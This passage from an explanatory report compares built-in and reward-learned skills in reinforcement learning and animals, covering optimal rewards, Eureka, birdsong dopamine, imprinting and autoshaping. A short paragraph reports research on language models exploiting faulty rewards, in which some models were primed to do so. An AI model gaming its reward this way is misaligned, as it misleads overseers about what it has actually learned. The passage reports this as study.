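Pass@k can overstate what a learner could already do. An untrained line-following robot moving at random makes five correct moves in a row about once in 243 tries, so with 1,000 tries it would almost certainly pass, but nobody would say it could already follow lines. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random output would eventually pass any problem. But the chance of producing a page of valid mathematics by picking words at random is so small that it remains negligible over 128 attempts, so their result is much better evidence of prior ability than the robot's would be.

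Their conclusion covers the training methods of early 2025. They leave open whether much longer training would change it, and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks.

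What a model already contains also affects which faults in a reward it will exploit. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit a faulty reward if it is too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers the reward. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of a similar size did not.

These models learned their mathematics from text before reward training began, so it is not innate. Whether a skill counts as built into the learner therefore depends on whether one takes learning to start with pretraining or with reward training, which is easy to overlook when one team pretrains a model and another rewards it.

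## How natural selection or a designer arrives at a reward

An engineer who knows something about lines can put that knowledge into steering rules or into a reward. Natural selection can also store information in either place, because genes can build an animal's reward generator, which Barto stresses is part of its body.

### When a reward is worth more than a skill

Suppose the factory that makes the line-followers accidentally swaps the motor wires on one robot in ten. The steering rules work from the first move on a correctly wired robot and never work on the others. The learner can learn with either wiring but earns nothing for its first 50 moves. Over a life of 5,000 moves, programmed robots would average 4,500 moves on the line and trained robots 4,950. Over a life of 400 moves, the programmed robots would be ahead, 360 to 350. They would also be ahead over 5,000 moves if one learner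 in ten drove off a ledge and broke before it learned anything, because the trained robots' average would then drop to 4,455.

Building in a skill is therefore better if the world rarely changes, if life is short compared with the time needed to learn, or if early mistakes are often fatal. A reward also needs some things to stay the same. The line-follower's reward works with either wiring, but only while following the line remains worthwhile.

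Johnson, in *How does this robot know it has arms?*, asked an online robotics forum how babies discover their limbs. One contributor replied that newborns react with fear if the person holding them lets them drop a few inches, and took this as a sign of inborn knowledge about the physical world. Curt Welch thought a much smaller built-in part would be enough. He suggested that evolution gave our tree-living ancestors a sensor for dropping and linked it to a negative reward. If only the pain of landing could teach young chimpanzees to hold on, many would die before they learned. With the sensor, a chimpanzee could learn to hold on without hitting the ground.

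This works only if the animal has some harmless drops to learn from, since the sensor is no help to an animal that falls from the treetop on its first slip. Suppose an animal needs ten negative signals before it grips reliably, and one hard landing in five is fatal. If only hard landings give the signal, about 11% of animals survive all ten. If every slip gives the signal and only one slip in 20 ends in a hard landing, each slip has a 1% chance of killing the animal, and about 90% survive all ten.

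Another contributor pointed out that the newborn's reaction is the Moro reflex, in which the baby throws out its arms and legs. A reflex could occur without any negative reward, so the reaction is not evidence for Welch's sensor. Welch's example still explains how a built-in reward could teach an animal about a danger before the danger harms it.

Welch accepts that animals need some built-in skills, because they might otherwise die before learning to walk. He suggests that a robot with a clumsy built-in gait might improve it in hours, while learning to walk from scratch might take months or years. But he considers this head start unimportant for AI, because engineers can keep a machine alive while it learns. Designers can therefore rely on reward alone where natural selection could not.

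### The optimal reward problem

An obvious reward to build in is one that pays out exactly when an animal's fitness, its success in leaving offspring, increases. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a different reward can produce more fitness. They defined the *optimal reward* as the one whose learner attains the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), state this as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

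r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)], with e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

A is the learner, including its learning rule and settings, and r is one of the rewards it could have. P is a probability distribution over environments, and e is an environment drawn from it. The history h is everything that happens to the learner during a lifetime in e with reward r. F turns that history into a fitness score, E averages the scores over environments and over chance events within them, and "arg max" selects the reward with the highest average.

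A program can estimate the average fitness for one reward by simulating many lives. For each life, it draws an environment, starts a fresh learner, lets the learner learn from the reward until death, and then counts the learner's fitness. The learner never receives F. The best reward can't do worse than using fitness itself as the reward, because that is one of the candidates.

In the 2009 experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners changed only between lives. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning over 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning one number to every combination of hunger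 and thirst.

The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, although water had no fitness value of its own. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

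The penalty probably helps because it makes the benefit of drinking immediate. If only eating is rewarded, the agent has to find food after drinking, and the value of eating then has to spread back through its table to the water. Even with the penalty, the agent had to learn where the water was. Its regular trips between food and water might look inborn, but only the penalty for hunger and thirst was built in.

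In another experiment, food was available only inside closed boxes, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward penalised hunger less just after the agent had opened a box. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which would have looked something like play to an observer. By the time food appeared, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to get at the contents.

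### Why the best reward depends on the learner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that well-designed rewards can make up for a learner's limits. A learner rewarded only for fitness would eventually behave in the fittest way if it had a long enough life, adequate senses and a learning rule that finds the best policy. A different reward is useful when the learner lacks one of these.

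The effect is very large in a second experiment from the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could detect only when it was on the same square. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves using a model of what usually followed each action, but the model used only what the bird could sense at that moment, so after a meal it wrongly predicted more food in the same place.

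| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

With a reward for eating only, the bird usually got stuck after eating about one worm. The best reward also included a novelty bonus equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The novelty bonus had a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating, and it kept the bird searching all three corridors for its whole life. A bird that could remember where it had just eaten would need the bonus much less.

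Potential-based reward shaping could not have produced this change. It can speed up learning, but it leaves the best policy the same, and staying put looked best under the bird's faulty model.

These results complicate the swap test, because the reward that suits one learner may not suit another. They also mean a designer can have good reason to reward something other than what they want. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) recommends this for limited agents and gives a method for gradually improving the reward while the agent uses it.

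### Letting rewards and skills evolve together

Singh and colleagues varied the reward and started every learner without the skill. Natural selection can change both the reward and the behaviour a learner starts with. In a 1991 simulation, David Ackley and Michael Littman gave each agent two small neural networks. An action network selected the agent's behaviour, and an evaluation network rated the results and trained the action network. Agents inherited fixed weights for the evaluation network and starting weights for the action network, but not what their parents had learned. Ackley and Littman reported that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

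Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network's task was easy because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents reproduced and which died. They also explain why any learner of this type needs an evaluation it did not learn. If an animal learned its evaluation, it would need another evaluation to guide that learning, and so on without end.

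Their own agents received no such help. Each lived in a world of 16 states with four possible actions. Every state added −1, 0 or 1 to fitness, but the agent received only the state's number in binary code. Populations of 60 agents began with random weights, and fitter agents had more offspring, whose weights usually differed slightly from their parents'. Batali and Grundy compared agents that could not learn with agents that learned over 100 or 500 rounds, each covering all 16 states. The fitness score included the mistakes made while learning. After 200 generations, the average fitness per action was as follows for one type of agent:

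| World | No learning | 100 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world. A second type of agent benefited there only with 500 rounds, and a third type didn't benefit anywhere.

Small-world's rules suggest why. A state is good if its number is divisible by four, bad if the remainder is one and neutral otherwise. Each action moves the agent forward by one, two or three states, in a pattern that repeats every three states. Because the pattern of good and bad states repeats every four states and the pattern of moves every three, the pattern of best actions repeats only every 12. It is simpler to specify which states are good than what to do in each of them, so evolution could build in the first and leave the second to learning. In the other two worlds,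 dividing the problem this way didn't make it easier. A reward is worth building in when the goal is simple but the way to reach it is complicated, even if the world never changes.

The evolved rewards did not match fitness accurately. In one small-world agent, the evaluation network gave high scores to the neutral states 2, 10 and 14. From state 12 the agent can't reach any good state, and two of its four actions lead to state 13, which is bad. The high score for state 14 taught it to go there instead. Because its learning rule treated every result as either right or wrong, an accurate, middling score for state 14 would not have taught it to choose a neutral state when it couldn't reach a good one. The distorted reward made up for a limit of the learner, as in the experiments with hunger and worms.

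### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that a behaviour that animals first have to learn can later become built in, although no animal inherits what its parents learned. This is now called the *Baldwin effect*. Suppose a population has a good built-in reward and each animal takes 100 attempts to learn a skill. An animal born with a slight tendency towards the right behaviour might need only 80, so it benefits from the skill sooner and is likely to have more offspring. Its descendants might need 60, then 40, until some have the skill without practice. In the meantime, learning keeps the population alive and makes a partial tendency useful, whereas a partial skill might be useless without learning.

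Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's well-known 1987 model of this effect left out the evolution of the reward. The experimenters decided when a learner had found the solution and should stop. In Batali and Grundy's simulations, the reward had to evolve as well. In small-world, agents of the first generation didn't improve with practice, because their evaluation networks were random, but agents of generation 20 did. By generation 400, the third type of agent performed better before any learning than its ancestors in generation 20 had after 100 rounds.

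This fits Baldwin's account, but it doesn't show that learning caused the skill to become built in. Populations that couldn't learn also evolved better behaviour, and by generation 200 they did about as well in small-world as this type of learner. To show that learning was the cause, one would have to show that untrained behaviour improves faster in a population that learns than in one that can't.

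Batali and Grundy also tested what happens if a skill can't become built in. They gave the trained network new random weights at the start of each life, so that only the evaluation network could evolve. The agents did much worse. But the third type of agent evolved a more accurate evaluation network than when the skill could evolve too, because without a built-in skill it needed a better reward.

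If Baldwin was right, a learned behaviour that looks innate may become innate over generations. It could look equally reliable throughout the change, while the share of it that each animal had to learn fell from all to none. The change may also stop partway, because once practice takes up very little of an animal's life, shortening it further brings little benefit. A skill that depends on local conditions, such as where the water is, can't become innate at all.

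### Rewards that programs write

Designers rarely search through thousands of rewards. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that a person usually programs the reward by hand, and doubts that this can work for agents that must operate in many new environments.

One way to choose a reward by hand is to copy what evolution seems to have built into people. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposes rewarding social robots based on the emotions in people's faces and voices. He argues that a robot with fewer built-in social cues than a baby would need too much experience to learn, while a robot with more would be pushed towards its designer's idea of good manners, which might not be the best. COVID restrictions prevented experiments with robots, so he tested the reward on 437 short video clips. Its scores correlated at 0.49 with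 people's ratings of how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused each scene. The reward often misclassified lively but neutral scenes as fear or anger, so a robot trained on it might learn to keep people subdued.

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to write rewards. GPT-4 was given a description of a task and the code of the simulated environment, and it wrote several reward functions as code. A standard learner trained on each one, and GPT-4 revised the most successful using the results. This is a version of the optimal reward problem, with the task score in place of fitness. Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

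The learner was the same in both cases, so the choice of reward considerably affected the skill it acquired. But a reward function written as code can give credit for getting closer to a target or moving smoothly, as well as for success, and each such term gives some guidance on how to do the task. With enough of these terms, a reward would come close to Lese and Lyman's, which calculated the correct turn for the robot to copy.

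Even a detailed reward may not be enough. Eureka's best-known result was a simulated hand that could spin a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions, then trained the same policy to spin it. The result therefore depended partly on the order of training.

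## Animal behaviour with and without learning from reward

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, partly as an account of how animals might learn. His later lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, list eight doubts about that account. One is that an animal's final behaviour is often innate, and he asks whether animals could plausibly inherit a reward function. Unlearned behaviour needs no reward to explain it, but learned behaviour may look innate if every member of the species learns it from the same built-in reward.

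The slides leave the question open, and the answer may well differ between behaviours. For each one, it helps to ask what the built-in reward would be, whether the animal had time to learn from it, and what the experimenters changed.

### Imprinting

Chicks and ducklings can walk soon after hatching, and they approach and follow conspicuous objects. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* explains that the object is normally the mother or a sibling, but that the young birds will follow many inanimate objects if no other bird is present. The young bird comes to prefer the object it has been following, a process called imprinting.

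The built-in reward could be the sight of something conspicuous. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese tested this in the late 1960s by letting newly hatched chicks and ducklings step on a pedal to turn on a flashing light. The birds are unlikely to have inherited a skill for operating pedals, but they learned to do it before they had imprinted on anything, so the light was rewarding without imprinting.

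Other experiments used an object the bird had already imprinted on. Moriyama, Kazama and colleagues (2015), in *Resurgence of chicks' key-peck responding with an imprinted stimulus or food*, exposed 31 chicks to either a moving red cylinder or a moving yellow ball. They selected the ten that most clearly preferred the object they had seen, then trained five to peck a key for a four-second view of it and the other five to peck for food. Both groups learned, although the researchers shaped the pecking in stages and put a black spot on each key to attract pecks.

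The timing of imprinting also matters. In a 1966 experiment by Howard Hoffman and colleagues, ducklings learned to peck a key for a view of their imprinting object only if they had first encountered it within six to eight hours of hatching, according to the abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club. In a follow-up, Behaviorist Book Club reports, each peck brought the object into view for 15 seconds, and some of the pecking persisted when the birds were 60 days old. Early experience therefore seems to fill a gap in the reward generator, since a duckling hatches without a reward for seeing a yellow ball but can acquire one.

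It is less clear that the birds learn to follow because following brings this reward. They might, since a chick gets a better view of an object by walking towards it. But the chick might also have a built-in tendency to approach, which would get it moving before any learning. Fourteen of Moriyama and colleagues' chicks saw their object from a separate chamber and could not follow it, while the other 17 could. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they imprinted. Chicks can therefore acquire the preference without following the object. To show that reward teaches following itself, an experimenter would have to change what following achieves, for example by making the object retreat whenever the chick approached.

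### Birdsong

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until he can copy it. Nobody feeds him when he sings well, so if he learns from reward, the reward has to come from inside him. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues compare this with practising the piano, where an A-sharp is a mistake only if the player wanted a different note at that moment.

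Researchers recorded from 125 neurons in the midbrains of 26 finches. A computer detected a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, 44% of the time, at random, played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over it. The bird then heard itself sing the syllable wrongly. In 17 of the neurons, firing dropped by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the computer did not distort the syllable, the same neurons fired 77% more than usual just after the moment when the distortion would have come.

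This resembles the error term in Q-learning, which compares a result with what the learner expected. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.51 from the first and 0.80 from the second. A clean rendition is then 0.49 better than expected for the first syllable but only 0.20 better for the second. Firing increased by 67% and 22% after clean renditions, which is close to that ratio. It decreased by about the same amount when either syllable was distorted, although the simple calculation predicts a bigger decrease for the second. Dopamine neurons also respond to disappointing food rewards in this uneven way.

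The distortion counted as an error only while the bird was singing. When Gadagkar and colleagues played clean and distorted recordings of the birds' own songs to the birds while they were silent, the 17 neurons responded equally to both, which suggests that the error signal was not just a reaction to an unpleasant sound. The researchers traced 14 neurons to Area X, a part of the brain that finches need to learn songs, and 13 of them carried the error signal.

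These were adult birds hearing artificial mistakes. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young males from day 61 to day 100, as they developed their songs. The researchers measured dopamine in Area X and compared each rendition of a syllable with the 11 before it. For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the renditions closest to the bird's eventual adult version, and for all 25 it fell after those furthest from it. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. For example, if louder versions of a syllable had come with more dopamine, later versions tended to get louder.

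Experiments that interfere with dopamine directly give stronger evidence than this correlation that it causes the learning. The 2025 review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches copied their tutor's song poorly after researchers depleted the dopamine in Area X. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that young birds also need acetylcholine, another signalling chemical, but that only dopamine tracks the quality of the song. Adults seem to need the dopamine signal too. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) blocked dopamine signalling at the start of song sequences, and the adults' songs gradually deteriorated. The effect would probably have been more immediate if dopamine only gave birds the energy to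 sing.

Birdsong is the best-documented case in this report of a natural skill learned from an internal reward. Someone who had heard only adult finches could easily think the skill was inborn. But the finch's reward is more complicated than the one the line-follower gets from its light sensor, because the finch has to learn what counts as a good song before it can reward itself for singing one.

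*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how a young bird might acquire a standard for judging its own song. While the bird listens to its tutor, a network in its brain learns to cancel the sound it expects at each moment. If the network expects a sound of strength 3 and receives 3, the remainder is 0. If it receives 5, the remainder is 2. When the bird later sings, the same network produces a remainder whenever the song departs from the tutor's, and the bird can learn by treating this remainder as a penalty. A simple reinforcement learner trained on the model's error signal learned to reproduce the sound patterns of real finch songs. This shows that a bird could acquire its standard without being told which renditions are good, but not that finches do it this way.

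Part of the song also seems to be built in. Makoto Araki and colleagues reported in 2016 that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. They also found neurons that responded to the gaps and fired selectively to zebra finch song during the learning period. The fostering result could mean that the finches have a built-in standard for timing and learn from it, or that they have a built-in rhythm that needs no reward.

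A finch may not have a single reward number, either. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that bursts of noise can act as a penalty for singing, teaching a bird to change the pitch of a syllable, and as a reward for going to a place, making the bird prefer it. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the brain area studied project to the song system, and these are the ones that carry the song signal. An experimenter who tested only where a finch likes to sit would draw the wrong conclusion about what rewards its singing.

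### Infants at the visual cliff

A contributor to Johnson's forum thread argued that human babies have a built-in fear of heights. He described an experiment in which crawling babies refused to cross a sheet of glass over a drop. He took their fear to be unlearned because they had never fallen from a height.

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published their *visual cliff* experiment in 1960. A board runs across the middle of a glass table. On one side, a patterned surface lies directly under the glass, and on the other it lies well below. Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months by having their mothers call them from each side. All 27 infants who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three of them crawled onto the deep side.

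But the infants had to be able to crawl to take part, so they had already had weeks or months to learn. Gibson and Walk got much better evidence of a built-in skill from other species. Chicks less than a day old avoided the deep side, as did young goats and lambs as soon as they could stand.

Joseph Campos and colleagues avoided the problem by lowering babies over the glass and measuring their heart rates. Their 1992 paper reported that wariness grew with experience of moving around rather than simply with age. Babies who couldn't yet crawl but had used a wheeled walker showed a faster heartbeat over the deep side, while other babies of the same age did not. Parents who give their babies walkers may differ from other parents, but a 2013 experiment by Audun Dahl and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning babies either to practise driving a small motorised cart or to have no such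 practice. The drivers became warier of heights.

These results favour learning, but not necessarily learning from reward. Dahl and colleagues argue that falls, whose pain would be the obvious reward, don't explain the change. They think babies who move themselves learn to keep track of their own movement using what they see at the edges of their vision. Over a drop, this information suddenly disappears, which is unsettling. If they are right, the baby learns to predict what it will see, and the fear may be a built-in response when that prediction fails.

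Others question the role of experience itself. In 1981, John Richards and Nancy Rader reported that babies who began to crawl early were more likely to cross the deep side, which suggested that the timing of brain development mattered more than practice. Karen Adolph and Kari Kretch accept that experience matters but doubt that babies learn a general fear of heights. In their 2013 experiment, which used a real drop with an adult ready to catch the child, 12-month-olds who were experienced crawlers avoided large drops. Twelve-month-olds who had only recently begun to walk often stepped over the edge. A learned fear of heights should have survived the change from crawling to walking, so babies may instead have to learn what they can safely do each time they start moving in a new way.

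### Walking, swimming and startling

Marcus points out that many animals can walk and avoid some obstacles within moments of birth. An animal that really does this at its first attempt can't have learned it from reward, because it has received no reward for walking.

An hour can be enough time to learn to walk. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, using only real-world experience. Their reward had separate terms for things like being upright and moving forward, which gave the robot a lot of guidance. Still, a foal that stands on its fourth attempt and walks well by the end of the afternoon could have improved partly by learning from its falls. Its first steps are therefore better evidence of what was built in than its gait a few hours later.

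Preventing practice altogether gives stronger evidence. In the 1920s, the psychologist Leonard Carmichael raised salamander embryos in an anaesthetic that stopped them from moving but let them grow. Once other embryos of the same age were swimming freely, he put the anaesthetised ones into fresh water. Within about half an hour they were swimming too. The drug took some of that time to wear off, which left very little for trial and error.

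Late appearance is equally weak evidence of learning. In the thread, Clifford Heath described a son who could stand unsupported at five and a half months but didn't take a step for another two and a half. Heath thought the boy was trying to work out how to lift one foot, but also said the boy's legs weren't strong enough until he was eight months old. Practice, muscle growth or both could explain the delay.

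The Moro reflex, the newborn's startle on being dropped, needs neither practice nor reward, and it usually disappears within a few months. Curt Welch suggested in the same thread that smiling, laughing and crying are also hard-wired, and that they show other people the state of the learning system. On this view, a cry could show that the baby has received a negative reward even though reward didn't teach it to cry. That is possible, but we can't tell from a cry alone whether the baby has learned anything.

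### Pecking that cancels the food

If a key lights up shortly before a pigeon gets grain, the pigeon begins to peck the key, even though the grain would come anyway. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams changed the setup so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. To eat, the pigeons only had to leave the key alone, but many kept pecking it.

A Q-learner would soon stop pecking, except when it chose at random. Suppose that waiting earns a reward of 1, pecking earns 0, both entries start at 0 and α is 0.5. After one trial on which the learner waits, the entry for waiting is 0.5 and the entry for pecking is still 0. A learner that chooses at random on one trial in ten would then peck on only 5% of trials.

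An adult pigeon has pecked at food all its life, so its behaviour might be an old habit that the new rule was too weak to break. Woodruff and Starr (1978) ruled this out in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*. They fed chicks by hand in the dark from the third day after hatching, so the birds had never pecked at food or dipped their beaks in water. In the experiment, a key lit up for six seconds in one of two colours. After one colour, a researcher took the chick out of the box and put food, water or sand into its beak. Touching the key while it showed that colour cancelled the delivery.

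The chicks were in five groups of four. Those in the food group first touched the key after 11 to 21 pairings of light and food. By their fifth session, they were touching it on 20% to 90% of the trials on which it signalled food, even though they lost the food each time they did. The chicks that received sand never approached the colour that signalled it. Chicks also didn't touch the key if food came at random times unrelated to the light.

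The most revealing result is the form of the movements, which the researchers classified as pecks or drinking motions:

| What the light signalled | Quick pecks with an open beak | Slow drinking motions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 137 | 3 |
| Water | 5 | 142 |

The chicks treated the key as if it were the thing it predicted. When the food or water arrived in their beaks, they just swallowed and fidgeted, so they hadn't copied these movements from their responses to it. They also didn't build up the movements gradually. No chick had more than four rewarded approaches before it first touched the key, and half the chicks went straight to the complete sequence.

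The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers did the classifying themselves, from beside the box. Another observer watched some sessions by video and almost always agreed with them, but they kept no systematic record of this. The chicks that received water became so weak that the researchers gave them free access to dry food after the fourth session, and the chicks soon pecked at it. But these chicks went on to make drinking motions at the key, which practice at eating can't explain.

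Woodruff and Starr conclude that the movements are built in and that learning determines what sets them off. This learning is classical conditioning, in which an animal links a signal with whatever follows it, regardless of what the animal does. Although food was involved, the chicks weren't learning to do whatever brought more of it, because they would then have eaten more.

This also affects the evidence on imprinting. A chick that pecks a key to see its yellow ball may partly be directing social behaviour at the key, because the key signals the ball. Moriyama and colleagues considered this possibility and reported that when the key stopped working, their chicks' pecking came with other behaviour related to the imprinted object. Stepping on a pedal is less likely to be a built-in response to a flashing light, so Bateson and Reese's result is better evidence that the sight itself is a reward.

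### Animals that drift back to old habits

Keller and Marian Breland used food rewards to train animals for shows and advertisements. In their 1961 paper "The Misbehavior of Organisms", they described how successfully trained behaviour could later deteriorate. They taught a raccoon to drop coins into a box. It learned to deposit one coin, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. They also taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. After some weeks the pigs began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet.

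The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. Raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs, so both animals handled the coins as they would food. This delayed their eating. Watkins asks in his slides whether such cases are exceptions to learning from reward or something more fundamental.

The reward explanation could still hold if rooting is itself rewarding. Suppose a pig takes five moves to deliver a coin, receives a reward of 1 on the last move, and then starts again. With γ at 0.9, delivering coins forever is worth about 1.6. Rooting forever would be worth more if each rooting move earned just over 0.16. A small built-in reward for rooting could therefore undo the training, though the pig would discover this only after rooting at a few coins.

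If this explanation is right, and hunger doubles the reward for food but not the reward for rooting, a hungrier pig should deliver its coins faster. When the Brelands made their pig hungrier, it rooted more. Hunger could also increase the reward for rooting, since pigs root to find food, but an explanation that adds a new reward, or a new rule for an old one, after every surprising result can fit anything. The results with chicks suggest a simpler account, in which the coin comes to signal food and so sets off a built-in way of handling food. Neither account has been tested as carefully in the Brelands' animals as in the chicks, because the Brelands were reporting on years of commercial training rather than a controlled experiment.

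### Taste, illness and salt

In *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, Bryson describes a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling that challenged the idea that animals learn all associations equally well. Rats drank water with an unusual taste, accompanied by flashing lights and noise. Some later became ill, while others received an electric shock. The rats that had become ill then avoided the taste but not the lights and noise. The shocked rats did the opposite.

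A learner that receives only a reward number could not do this. If illness and shock each count as −1, and the taste and the lights are equally strong signals, the learner assigns −0.5 to each signal in both cases. The rats must have had some information about the kind of harm and a tendency to link illness with taste and shock with sights and sounds. They could have learned this tendency from eating and getting hurt before the experiment. But in 1982 Laurie Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, which linked a taste with illness and the texture of a surface with shock.

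The bias therefore seems to be built into the learner rather than the reward. A rat's avoidance of saccharin, for example, isn't innate, because the rat has to learn which flavour made it ill. But the mechanism it learns with is specialised for avoiding poison.

Bryson gives other examples of learners with a head start. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and pythons. Young vervets make these calls from an early age but apply them too broadly. They may give the eagle call for anything in the sky or the python call for a stick. They seem to start with rough categories and learn to narrow them. The psychologist Randy Gallistel and his colleagues conclude from such cases that individual learning evolves only when a behaviour has to adjust faster than natural selection can change it. A barn owl, for instance, has to learn to locate prey by sound because the details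 depend on the shape of its head.

Philip Hineline and Howard Rachlin taught pigeons to peck a key to avoid shocks, though it took special training. The pigeons' built-in tendencies made this difficult, because pecking is part of how a pigeon eats, while flapping is part of how it escapes. Bryson cites Hineline and Rachlin but goes too far in saying that pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid a shock, but not to peck to avoid one.

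In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt in the mouth of water several times saltier than the sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of sodium, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again.

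The table in the line-follower's learner could not produce this change. Suppose a squirt of salt has a reward of −1 for a normal rat and 1 for a rat that needs salt. With α at 0.5, five squirts bring the entry for approaching the lever down to −0.97. The entry is still −0.97 when the rat becomes short of salt, and it rises above 0 only after the rat tastes salt in that state.

A learner that stores "this lever means salt" instead of a single value could respond at once. It would predict the salt and apply its current reward to that prediction, which would give 1. This requires the learner, or something connected to it, to be able to use the reward generator to evaluate an event that hasn't happened yet. Mollenauer's rats, which slowed down as soon as they were no longer hungry, also suggest this, but they had presumably been both hungry and full many times before. The salt-deprived rats had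 no such history, so they can't have learned from experience that salt is good when the body lacks it.

The rats had learned what the lever signalled, and their appetite for salt was built in. Reward had never strengthened their approach to the lever and had instead taught them to avoid it. An observer who saw only the final test might call the approach innate because the rats did it without practice, but rats that had not learned about the lever would have had no reason to approach it.

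### Chicks and networks with the same experience

In most of these cases, doubts remain about what the animal experienced before the experiment. *Controlled rearing* reduces these doubts by restricting and recording an animal's experience from birth or hatching. Douglas Spalding used the method as early as 1872, when he deprived chicks of sight for different periods to find out when they would become attached to their mothers (Timberlake, 2001).

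Marcus cites two recent studies of newborn chicks as evidence of built-in knowledge. One, by Samantha and Justin Wood, found that chicks could recognise faces, and the other found that they could distinguish the movement of living things from other movement. A chick that has never seen an animal but walks towards a lifelike pattern of moving dots must have a built-in preference, which could serve as a reward. The chicks in the face study, however, had spent their first days with a face on a screen, so they had a chance to learn what it looked like. The built-in part could have been a good method for learning about objects.

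The Woods' laboratory has since compared chicks with artificial networks. In the basic experiment, a chick spends its first week in a chamber with blank walls and two screens. The only object it sees is a virtual one that turns through a limited range of angles. In the second week, one screen shows that object from new angles while the other shows a different object, and a camera records which screen the chick stays near. Chicks can often recognise their object from the new angles.

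Recognising an object from new angles after so little experience may not require built-in knowledge of how objects look when they turn. In 2021, Donsuk Lee and colleagues recreated the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around in it would see, and trained networks on the images. Lalit Pandey and colleagues did the same in 2023 with vision transformers, a type of network with fewer built-in assumptions about images. These networks learned by treating views close together in time as related. Both teams found that networks trained on this limited experience could recognise the object from new angles.

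Neither result involved learning from reward. The networks learned from the images themselves, and the researchers then tested them with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, which chicks never receive. The comparison shows that a general method can extract enough information from the chick's surroundings to recognise an object. It doesn't explain why a chick wants to be near the object. For that, the chick still needs a built-in reward or a built-in tendency to approach.

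A 2024 project from the same laboratory, by Joshua McGraw and colleagues, did use reward. They raised artificial fish in virtual tanks modelled on those of real fish. Each fish had a network that learned by reinforcement, and its reward was a curiosity bonus for prediction errors. The artificial fish came to swim in groups and to prefer members of their own group, although the reward was not specifically for being near other fish. Curiosity may have been enough because other fish are presumably among the hardest things to predict in a bare tank. Real fish may have a more specific reward for company, but the experiment shows that social behaviour can develop without one.

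### What an inherited reward would have to specify

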